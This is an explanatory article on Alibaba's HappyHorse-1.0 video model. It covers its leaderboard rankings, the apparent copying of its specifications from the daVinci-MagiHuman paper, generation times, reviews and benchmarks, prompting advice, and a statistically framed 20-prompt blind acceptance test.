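HappyHorse-1.0 has since dropped out of the top ten in the rankings that still list it. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked it ninth, with a score of 1084. By about October, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a later edition of the same ranking, had it twelfth, at 1042 with a margin of 17 points. HappyHorse 1.1, the model's successor, was tenth at 1061, and Alibaba's other video model, Wan 3.0, was fifth at 1127.

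HappyHorse's scores of 1084 in August and 1042 in October aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed the model it fixes at 1000 from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro to Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro). HappyHorse's lead over that Kling model grew from 12 points to 42 over the same period, so the lower score doesn't mean that HappyHorse did worse.

The change between spring and August is harder to explain. In image-to-video with sound, HappyHorse went from 14 points behind Seedance 2.0 to 107 points behind, a gap at which Seedance would win about 65% of their contests. New competitors can lower a model's rank, but they shouldn't widen the gap between two older models that much.

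The cause may be a change in voters or clips. Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis stops counting votes on a model's earlier clips when the model moves to a new host. HappyHorse entered the Arena during closed testing, so its first clips must have come from a private service. If Artificial Analysis later replaced them with clips from the public API, the August score is a better guide to what customers get. Artificial Analysis gives no reason in its rankings, so this is a guess.

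HappyHorse-1.0 declined less on Arena (2026), a separate site that also uses blind votes. Its text-to-video score there was 1444 in spring, against 1460 for Seedance 2.0, although the site labelled both results preliminary. By 1 December it had lost only 16 points, scoring 1428, and was in 13th place. It fell in rank mainly because stronger models arrived, such as Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which leads at 1541 and would beat HappyHorse about two times in three. HappyHorse is still 60 points ahead of OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro.

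| Ranking | Spring 2026 | Latest known |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video without sound | 1st | Not known |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video with sound | Level with Seedance 2.0 | Not known |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | 2nd | 12th, about October |
| Arena, text-to-video | 2nd | 13th, 1 December |

An overall rank also hides differences between subjects. Artificial Analysis now sorts its prompts by use, such as advertising, animation or property tours, and by skill, such as lip-sync or readable text. It publishes a separate ranking for each category that has enough votes. An online shoe retailer would learn more from the retail ranking than from the overall one.

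### The architecture claim and the daVinci-MagiHuman paper

fal's press release describes HappyHorse as a "unified 40-layer self-attention Transformer". A Transformer splits its input into small pieces, called tokens, and calculates how each piece relates to the others. Engineers call this calculation attention, and the model repeats it in a series of layers. Many video models handle text, pictures and sound in separate streams and use cross-attention to pass information between them. In a single-stream model, all the tokens sit in one sequence and self-attention connects them directly. A token for the sound of a door slamming can then influence the tokens for the door itself.

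Another team described the same design in March 2026, shortly before HappyHorse appeared in the Arena. *Speed by Simplicity* (Liu and Cao, 2026) presents daVinci-MagiHuman, an open model from the research group SII-GAIR and the company Sand.ai. Liu and Cao led the work, and the team released the weights and the code for running the model.

The table compares the paper with what fal and several other websites wrote about HappyHorse.

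| Detail | HappyHorse-1.0, as others described it | daVinci-MagiHuman, in its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| Layers | 40 | 40 |
| Arrangement | First and last 4 treat each type of data separately, middle 32 shared | The same |
| Attention | Self-attention only | Self-attention only |
| Refinement steps | 8 | 8 |
| Method for reducing the steps | DMD-2 | DMD-2 |
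| Main spoken languages | Mandarin, Cantonese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French | The same seven |
| Five-second clip at 256p, one H100 | About 2 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Five-second clip at 540p, one H100 | About 8 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Five-second clip at 1080p, one H100 | About 38 seconds | 38.4 seconds |
| Word error rate | 14.60% | 14.60% |
| Software that speeds up the model | MagiCompiler | MagiCompiler |

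Some of these matches could be coincidence, since plenty of models could have 40 layers and two Chinese teams might well choose the same languages. The word error rate is much harder to explain that way. HappyHorse Fans' *HappyHorse movie level for everyone*, on an unofficial site, gives HappyHorse the same 14.60% that Liu and Cao reported for their own model. Liu and Cao had their model generate speech for a set of test prompts, transcribed it with a particular program and counted the share of words that came out wrong. A different model would almost certainly get a different result, and even the same model could if another program transcribed the speech.

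Another clue is the name MagiCompiler, which Liu and Cao use for their own software. *HappyHorse AI video generator review 2026* (2026), on another unofficial site, attributes it to HappyHorse and claims that it makes "timestep-free denoising" possible. In the paper, the two are unrelated. The compiler combines small calculations to make the model about 1.2 times as fast. Timestep-free denoising means that the model estimates the remaining noise from the noisy clip itself, without a separate signal. The reviewer had apparently seen the terms but not understood them.

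Smaller discrepancies also suggest copying. HappyHorse Fans lists the model at 150 billion parameters instead of 15 billion, which looks like a translation slip because Chinese writes 15 billion as 150 units of a hundred million. WaveSpeedAI noticed that one site listed six languages and another seven. The paper mentions "Chinese (Mandarin and Cantonese)", which a reader could count as one language or two.

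### Shared base or copied specifications

The match may mean that HappyHorse uses daVinci-MagiHuman or shares a base with it, or that unofficial websites copied the specifications from the paper and attributed them to HappyHorse.

A shared base is technically possible because Sand.ai and SII-GAIR published their weights, which Alibaba could have trained further. There is also a known link in the other direction, since daVinci-MagiHuman uses a component of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 to compress video.

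But HappyHorse must include more than the published daVinci-MagiHuman. The paper covers generation from text with an optional image, and all its timings are for five-second clips. HappyHorse makes clips of up to 15 seconds, accepts nine reference images and edits existing video.

HappyHorse also seems to be stronger than daVinci-MagiHuman. Raters have compared both with LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks. In Liu and Cao's test, with ten raters, daVinci-MagiHuman won 60.9% of its comparisons with LTX 2.3 and tied 17.2%, or about 70% if a tie counts as half a win. HappyHorse's score on Artificial Analysis predicts about 80% against either version of LTX 2.3 in that ranking. The comparison is rough because the raters and prompts differed, but it suggests that Alibaba would have had to improve daVinci-MagiHuman considerably to produce HappyHorse.

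A simpler explanation is that the specifications were copied from unofficial websites. On 8 April, *Happy Horse 1.0* traced them to happyhorse-ai.com and happyhorses.io, which promised downloads that did not exist. fal's product page attributes the parameter count, layer count and 38-second figure to "the team's own sites", but the team had no official website at the time, as TechNode also reported, so those sites can't have been its own.

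The sites had a reason to copy the figures. Their visitors wanted to know about a famous model that had no documentation, and a recent paper on a similar model offered a complete set. The sites' owners may even have believed the two models were the same, since nobody had yet claimed HappyHorse.

If the websites copied the figures, the figures would match regardless of what HappyHorse contains, so the match isn't evidence of a shared base. HappyHorse could still have one. fal is an official partner and could have received the same details privately from Alibaba, but it cites the websites and says that nobody has verified the figures. Its press release, however, presents the 40 layers as fact.

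Alibaba doesn't seem to have published a technical account that would settle the question. Alibaba Cloud's text-to-video reference covers settings and replies but not the model's design. Video-model researchers don't appear to have found a paper either. *WanPE* (2026), a September paper on improving prompts, cites a full technical report for Seedance 2.0 but only a website for HappyHorse 1.1. *SPARC* (2026), a November paper on faster video generation, also cites only a website for HappyHorse. By then Alibaba's team apparently had an official site, unlike in April.

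The number of layers makes little practical difference to developers who use the API, but it matters more to anyone who wants to run a similar model on their own machines. They can download daVinci-MagiHuman, but it may not perform like HappyHorse even though the two descriptions match.

### What the 38 seconds measured

fal's press release attributes the 38 seconds to "the team", while its product page has the heading "1080p in Under 40 Seconds". The figure almost certainly belongs to daVinci-MagiHuman. Liu and Cao measured 38.4 seconds for a five-second clip on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for data centres. fal's versions leave out the length of the clip, so a reader could wrongly expect a 15-second clip in the same time.

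The paper breaks the 38.4 seconds into three parts:

- 1.6 seconds to generate a small clip at 256p, with its sound
- 31.0 seconds to enlarge the picture to 1080p and add detail
- 5.8 seconds to turn the model's compressed data into ordinary video frames

Most of the time therefore goes into enlarging a small clip. daVinci-MagiHuman takes eight steps to make the small clip and five more to enlarge it, so fal's phrase "single forward pass" is also misleading if HappyHorse-1.0 works the same way. fal presumably meant that sound and picture share those steps.

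The 1.6-second figure also depends on distillation, which trains a copy of a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps. A company that cared more about quality than speed might use the slower original.

### How long customers waited

Several providers published timed examples, and all of them fall within Alibaba Cloud's estimate of one to five minutes.

| Example | Clip | Time |
|---|---|---|
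| daVinci-MagiHuman on one H100 | 5 seconds, 1080p | 38.4 seconds |
| Alibaba Cloud, text-to-video | 5 seconds, 720P | 79.5 seconds |
| Runware, image-to-video | Probably 5 seconds, 720p | 97 seconds |
| Pixazo, version not stated | Not stated | 111 seconds |
| Runware, reference-to-video | 6 seconds, probably 720p | 111 seconds |
| Runware, video edit | Not stated | 140 seconds |
| Runware, text-to-video | 5 seconds, 1080p | 154 seconds |

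The last row is the fairest comparison with the 38-second claim, because Runware's code shows a five-second clip at 1920 × 1080. That clip took 2 minutes 34 seconds to generate, about four times the claimed time. Runware charged $1.24 for it but $0.72 for the image-to-video example, or about $0.14 per second if that example lasted five seconds, so the table lists the example as probably 720p.

Alibaba Cloud's example is the most informative because its reply contains three timestamps. The customer submitted the task at 17:55:17.075, the server started it about 0.05 seconds later, and the task ended 79.5 seconds after that. Almost all the time therefore went into processing rather than queueing.

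The 38-second figure is difficult to apply to HappyHorse as Alibaba runs it. daVinci-MagiHuman needs 8 seconds at 540p and 38.4 at 1080p, so a 720p clip should fall somewhere in between. Alibaba's clip took at least twice as long. Alibaba may have used slower chips, shared one chip between several tasks, run a larger model or added steps such as a content check.

Pixazo's figure of 111 seconds comes from a sample message dated 22 May, with times that look like those of a real task. Another sample in Pixazo's documentation takes exactly 150 seconds, but it starts at 10:00:00 on 7 April, nearly three weeks before the API opened. Those times are probably placeholders, so the table leaves that sample out.

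One example isn't enough to establish the typical wait or how long the slowest waits are. Alibaba's task ran on 20 April, before the service opened to customers, when there was little competition for its machines. Runware chose its examples for a showcase and doesn't give the time of day or how busy the service was. Readers can't use the seven rows to rank the providers either, because the clips differ in length, resolution and version.

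### Why a customer waits longer than the chip works

Even if HappyHorse took 38 seconds on one H100, customers would usually wait longer. The request may first wait in a queue. The provider then has to fetch any input images and may check them for prohibited content. After the model finishes, the server has to compress the frames into an MP4 file and store it, and the developer's program has to download it.

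Polling adds to the wait, since a program that checks every 15 seconds, as Alibaba Cloud suggests, will detect a finished clip 7.5 seconds late on average. An outside provider that passes requests to Alibaba may add its own delay, for example if it also polls for the result.

A provider can also shorten the wait by splitting a clip between several chips. The time on a single H100 helps estimate the cost of running a model, but a customer's wait also depends on how many chips the provider uses and how busy they are. fal advertises its access as "one of the fastest" ways to use HappyHorse, but the press release gives no measured waiting time.

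Artificial Analysis measures speed in a better way, timing each job from sending the request to finishing the download. It checks the status every 100 milliseconds, so polling adds almost nothing to the measured time. For text-to-video, it repeats the test every two hours and publishes the median of the last three days, usually about 36 results. It tests with 10-second clips at 1080p, so its times would normally be longer than those for five-second clips.

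No figure for HappyHorse-1.0's total waiting time seems to be public. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many companies' models, has a field for it in its listing *HappyHorse 1.0*, but the field was blank in November 2026. The listing also showed that the model had returned results only about 62% of the time over the previous three days. That percentage covers one marketplace for a short period, but a failed request can easily take longer than a slow one, because the program has to notice the failure and start again.

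## Writing prompts and testing the output

Most early accounts of HappyHorse-1.0 came from companies that sold access to it, and none reported testing more than about a dozen prompts. Researchers have since tested the model on hundreds of tasks, mostly without sound. Their results are more reliable, but a company that wants talking presenters or product clips still has to test its own material. Twenty prompts are enough to expose common faults but too few to show which of two similar tools is better.

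### What early users reported

The most detailed account is Lanta AI's *HappyHorse 1.0 Review* (2026), which a seller of access published on 30 April. It describes three clips:

- The first animated a picture of a DJI Pocket 3 camera. The camera kept its shape and the logo stayed clear. However, the reviewer had made the opening picture with an image generator, so the clip could match the picture without matching the real camera.
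- The second used five images of the same camera and moved from its front to its side and back.
- The third came from text alone and fitted four shots of a barista making a latte into five seconds.

Lanta AI also warns that the model sometimes redesigns small product details, and that faces, hands and clothing can change in longer or more complex shots. The review reports none of these faults in its three clips, so they presumably appeared in other attempts. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how often the model produces a good clip.

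Curious Refuge, a school that sells courses in AI film-making, was less impressed. Its undated review, *Happy Horse 1.0*, gave the model 7.63 out of 10 and ranked it third, behind Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0. Movement was generally coherent, even in a scene with a monkey driving a cab, but faces and textures changed during a shot, characters' positions shifted, and the voices sounded robotic. This is the closest thing to an independent review from a film-maker, although the school doesn't say how many clips it tested or how it scored the model. It said a 15-second clip cost about $5.57, a third more than fal charged at 1080p, so it probably used a website rather than one of the cheaper APIs.

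Genra made a similar complaint about the voices, calling them "somewhat generic" and advising replacing the dialogue for branded work. Genra sells a service that uses HappyHorse, so its criticism is more credible than its praise.

WeShop AI, which sells AI image and video tools, made a short product advertisement with the model and liked that it came with sound. *HappyHorse 1.0 Review*, by Marine on the same site, describes a car door that closed itself when it should have stayed open. The remedy was to add a visible reason for it to stay open, a glowing blue wedge in the hinge. PixVerse, which makes its own video models and also sells HappyHorse, published six scenes, including a street-food stall with sizzling eggs, that show what the model can do. It chose them for a promotional guide, so they aren't evidence of the model's usual output.

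Two posts that look like developers' notes contain no results. *HappyHorse 1.0 API looks like a serious building block for video apps* (dong evan, 2026), written on launch day, includes the phrase "Tried through EvoLink" but describes no clips. *How to Use HappyHorse 1.0 API* (Evan-dong, 2026) offers six prompt templates and recommends EvoLink. The names suggest that one person wrote both.

CrePal's *HappyHorse 1.0 Review* (2026), which used about a dozen prompts, predates the API. It relied on hosted demos and, as it acknowledges, mixed the reviewer's own clips with samples from other users. No journalist or working developer seems to have published a test of the API from its first two months that counts failures as well as successes.

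### What researchers found

The most useful academic test for API customers is *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on video editing. It used 626 instructions, each asking for about three changes to a clip. An edit passed only if the model made the change and the result looked natural. HappyHorse-1.0 passed 55% of the time, Alibaba's Wan 2.7 passed 57%, and the best open model passed 30%.

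Of the two Alibaba models, Wan followed instructions more often (82% to 77%), but HappyHorse's edits looked more realistic and left the rest of the clip more intact. Some of the researchers work on Kling, a rival model that they did not test. The researchers used an Alibaba language model as the judge, though it agreed with people on more than 93% of the questions in a sample.

Developers can probably improve on that 55% by asking for one change at a time, but each extra edit costs money and may add new faults. *Thinking on Shots* (2026) applies a similar idea to long videos, using a system built on HappyHorse-1.0 that splits up a long list of instructions before editing.

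For new clips, *RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranked HappyHorse-1.0 fourth of 20 models in text-to-video, almost level with Kling 3.0 Pro. It came tenth when continuing from a supplied picture. All the clips were silent. For each task, the researchers made three clips with every model and kept the one an AI judge picked as best, so a customer who makes one clip should expect somewhat worse results.

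*MechVerse* (Jain, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models animate gears, hinges and other mechanisms. Six people rated the results, and HappyHorse scored 2.89 out of 5, just behind the top score of 2.91. However, the paper cites happyhorse.app, the unaffiliated site that fal used before the launch, as its source for the model, so the score may not be HappyHorse's.

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how outcomes vary across retries of the same prompt. For each scene, such as a coin toss, it generated 50 clips from the same picture and prompt and compared the outcomes with the real odds. Of the eleven models tested, HappyHorse was the furthest from those odds. Its average error was equivalent to a coin landing on the same side in 93 of 100 clips. In scenes without known odds, such as flipping a bottle, HappyHorse produced fewer than half of the possible outcomes.

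If a car door closes by itself in the first clip, it may also do so in the next five. Changing the prompt is likely to work better than paying for more attempts. Estimates of cost per usable clip assume that each attempt is independent, so they may overstate how much retries help.

Later benchmarks are less relevant to the April model. *RoboJudge* (2026) ranks "HappyHorse" first of 17 models on robot videos but lists no version number, and *Sci-VBench* (2026) tests version 1.1.

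### Prompting advice and the evidence for it

Most guides give the same three pieces of advice:

- **Name the camera move.** fal suggests a framing, a direction and a trigger, as in "Medium shot slowly tracking left as the subject turns toward the window". The model has to choose a camera position anyway, so a prompt that leaves it out gives up control of it.
- **Number the shots.** Labels such as "Shot 1" and "Shot 2" show where one action and camera angle end and the next begin. Without them, the model could blend two actions into one continuous take.
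- **For image-to-video, describe the motion.** The picture already fixes the subject, the setting and the light. A second description adds nothing if it agrees with the picture and may cause unwanted changes if it doesn't. Pixazo puts this rule in its API documentation: "Describe motion, not the subject".

The reasoning behind the tips is sound, but their repetition is weak evidence that they work. dong evan took them from "the launch material", and other writers may have done the same. Lanta AI's prompt for its camera clip also broke the third rule by describing the lens, screen and buttons at length, and the product still came out intact. One clip isn't enough to tell whether the description helped.

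For sound, fal recommends naming the language of any speech, choosing one background sound, and writing "no dialogue" if nobody should talk. fal's writer found that speech defaulted to English when the prompt named no language, though that test was on happyhorse.app.

The guides disagree about prompt length. fal recommends three or four detailed sentences, and its own prompt for a scene with a boxer has more than 110 words. PixVerse suggests a limit of about 100 words. Morphic, another AI video platform, warns in *Happy Horse 1.0* that faces drift and hands lose their shape when prompts exceed 60 words, and recommends cutting them to 20. None of the guides shows the same scene prompted at several lengths. A developer can start with about 50 words and add detail only where the model gets something wrong.

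Adding times to the shots may help. CrePal's *HappyHorse 1.0 Prompts* compared the same prompt with and without timing cues and found the timed version "noticeably tighter". The same guide claims clips can't exceed eight seconds, although the API allows 15. PixVerse's guide recommends drafts at 256p or 480p, which the API doesn't offer. Both guides may have mixed tips for the real model with details from other sites.

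### Rewriting a weak prompt

Suppose the kitchen equipment company is making its 10-second kettle advertisement with reference-to-video, where character1 is the presenter and character2 is the kettle. Its first prompt is "character1 makes tea with character2, cinematic."

1. "Makes tea" could mean many things, so the developer picks an action that fits the time: "character1 lifts character2 from its base and pours hot water into a white cup."
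2. The prompt has no camera direction. The developer adds: "Medium shot, the camera slowly pushes in as she pours."
3. "Cinematic" leaves the lighting open, so the developer replaces it with "Morning sun comes through a window on the left."
4. The model will generate sound whether or not the prompt mentions it. The developer asks for pouring water and no dialogue.
5. Ten seconds is long for one action, so the developer adds a second shot and gives each one a time range.

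The result is:

> Shot 1 (0–6s): Medium shot in a kitchen. character1 lifts character2 from its base and pours hot water into a white cup as the camera slowly pushes in. Morning sun comes through a window on the left. Sound of pouring water.
>
> Shot 2 (6–10s): Close-up of the full cup, steam rising, camera still. Quiet room. No dialogue in either shot.

The times in the prompt only guide the pacing. The API's `duration` setting controls the clip's length, so the developer also has to set it to 10.

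With image-to-video, the opening picture would already show the presenter, kettle, cup and light, so the prompt could be much shorter: "She lifts the kettle and pours as the camera slowly pushes in. No dialogue, only the sound of water."

### fal's promised comparison with Seedance 2.0

In its guide of 22 April, fal promised to show how HappyHorse compared with Seedance 2.0 "on the same brief", but the guide contains no such comparison. It has no Seedance clip, shared prompt or score, so it provides no evidence that either model is better.

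It does show three clips: a woman slicing lemons, a bookbinder and the boxer. Only the first includes speech, a single sentence in French. This is weak evidence for its praise of the lip-sync in Japanese, Korean and Mandarin as well as French, although the writer may have made other clips.

Even a finished comparison would have proved little, because happyhorse.app may not have been running HappyHorse. A fair comparison would use an authorised API for each model and hide the models' names from the judges.

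### A 20-prompt acceptance test

A developer can run such a comparison between HappyHorse and their company's current tool. It takes 40 clips from each. At fal, the HappyHorse clips cost $56 in total for five seconds each at 1080p.

1. Choose 20 prompts from real jobs before generating anything, and include some difficult ones.
2. Make two clips per prompt with each tool, at the same length, resolution and aspect ratio. Keep the bad ones.
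3. Ask someone who won't be judging to remove names and watermarks. For each prompt, that person puts each tool's two clips in a row and decides at random which row goes on top.
4. Have the judge choose the better row or call a tie.
5. Have the judge mark every clip separately on the points in the table below, still without knowing which tool made it.

The rows follow a design from *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), in which raters compared two rows of three clips with the model names hidden. Each prompt gets one vote because clips from the same prompt tend to share the same faults, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

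If the current tool makes silent clips, the judge should watch both rows without sound before voting. Otherwise the soundtrack would give HappyHorse away.

| Mark | What to check |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Every action in the prompt happens, in the right order |
| Identity | The person or product matches the photograph in both the first and last frames |
| Lip-sync | The mouth matches the words, according to someone fluent in the language |
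| Sound | The voice and effects are good enough to use, with nothing unwanted |

The judge should mark each criterion separately because a single vote can hide the reason for a result. In the editing benchmark, HappyHorse and Wan 2.7 had nearly the same pass rate, but a company that needs instructions followed exactly would prefer Wan. The judge should also record whether each clip is good enough to publish, since the share of publishable clips is needed to calculate the cost per usable clip.

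Writing the checks for each prompt in advance helps, such as "Does she lift the kettle before pouring?" Jia and colleagues found that task-specific checklists brought AI judges' text-to-video rankings closer to people's, raising the correlation from 0.75 to 0.87. An AI judge can save time on a large batch, but a person should still check small movements. In Jain and colleagues' tests, automatic scores tended to rise as the mechanisms became more complicated, while human scores fell.

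### How little 20 votes can prove

If HappyHorse wins 13 of the 20 votes, that is only weak evidence of a preference, because two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven in about 26% of tests. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of wins. The last column is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true win rate probably lies.

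| HappyHorse's wins out of 20 | Chance of a split this uneven if the tools are equal | Plausible true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26% | 43–82% |
| 14 | 12% | 48–85% |
| 15 | 4% | 53–89% |
| 17 | 0.3% | 64–95% |

HappyHorse needs to win at least 15 of 20 comparisons for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The judge should leave ties out of the count, which weakens the test further. With four ties, HappyHorse would need to win 13 of the remaining 16.

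A modest advantage will usually go unnoticed. If people prefer HappyHorse 60% of the time, about the lead it had in the Arena's silent text-to-video category at launch, it will reach 15 wins in only about one test in eight. Reliably detecting an advantage that size takes about 200 prompts.

Lip-sync is harder to judge because only some prompts include speech. If six do, HappyHorse would have to win all six to meet the 5% standard. Checking four marks also creates four chances of a lucky result, so the company should decide beforehand which one matters most.

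The test is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If one prompt in ten makes the presenter's face change, 20 prompts have an 88% chance of showing it at least once. A fault that affects up to about 14% of prompts could still fail to appear, so a clean result doesn't rule it out.

If HappyHorse wins between 6 and 14 votes, the company can choose based on price and the faults it saw, or run a larger test. The same 65% win rate over 100 prompts would be much stronger evidence, with a plausible range of 55% to 74%. The company should fix the number of prompts before starting, because stopping as soon as one tool pulls ahead makes a lucky streak look like a real difference.
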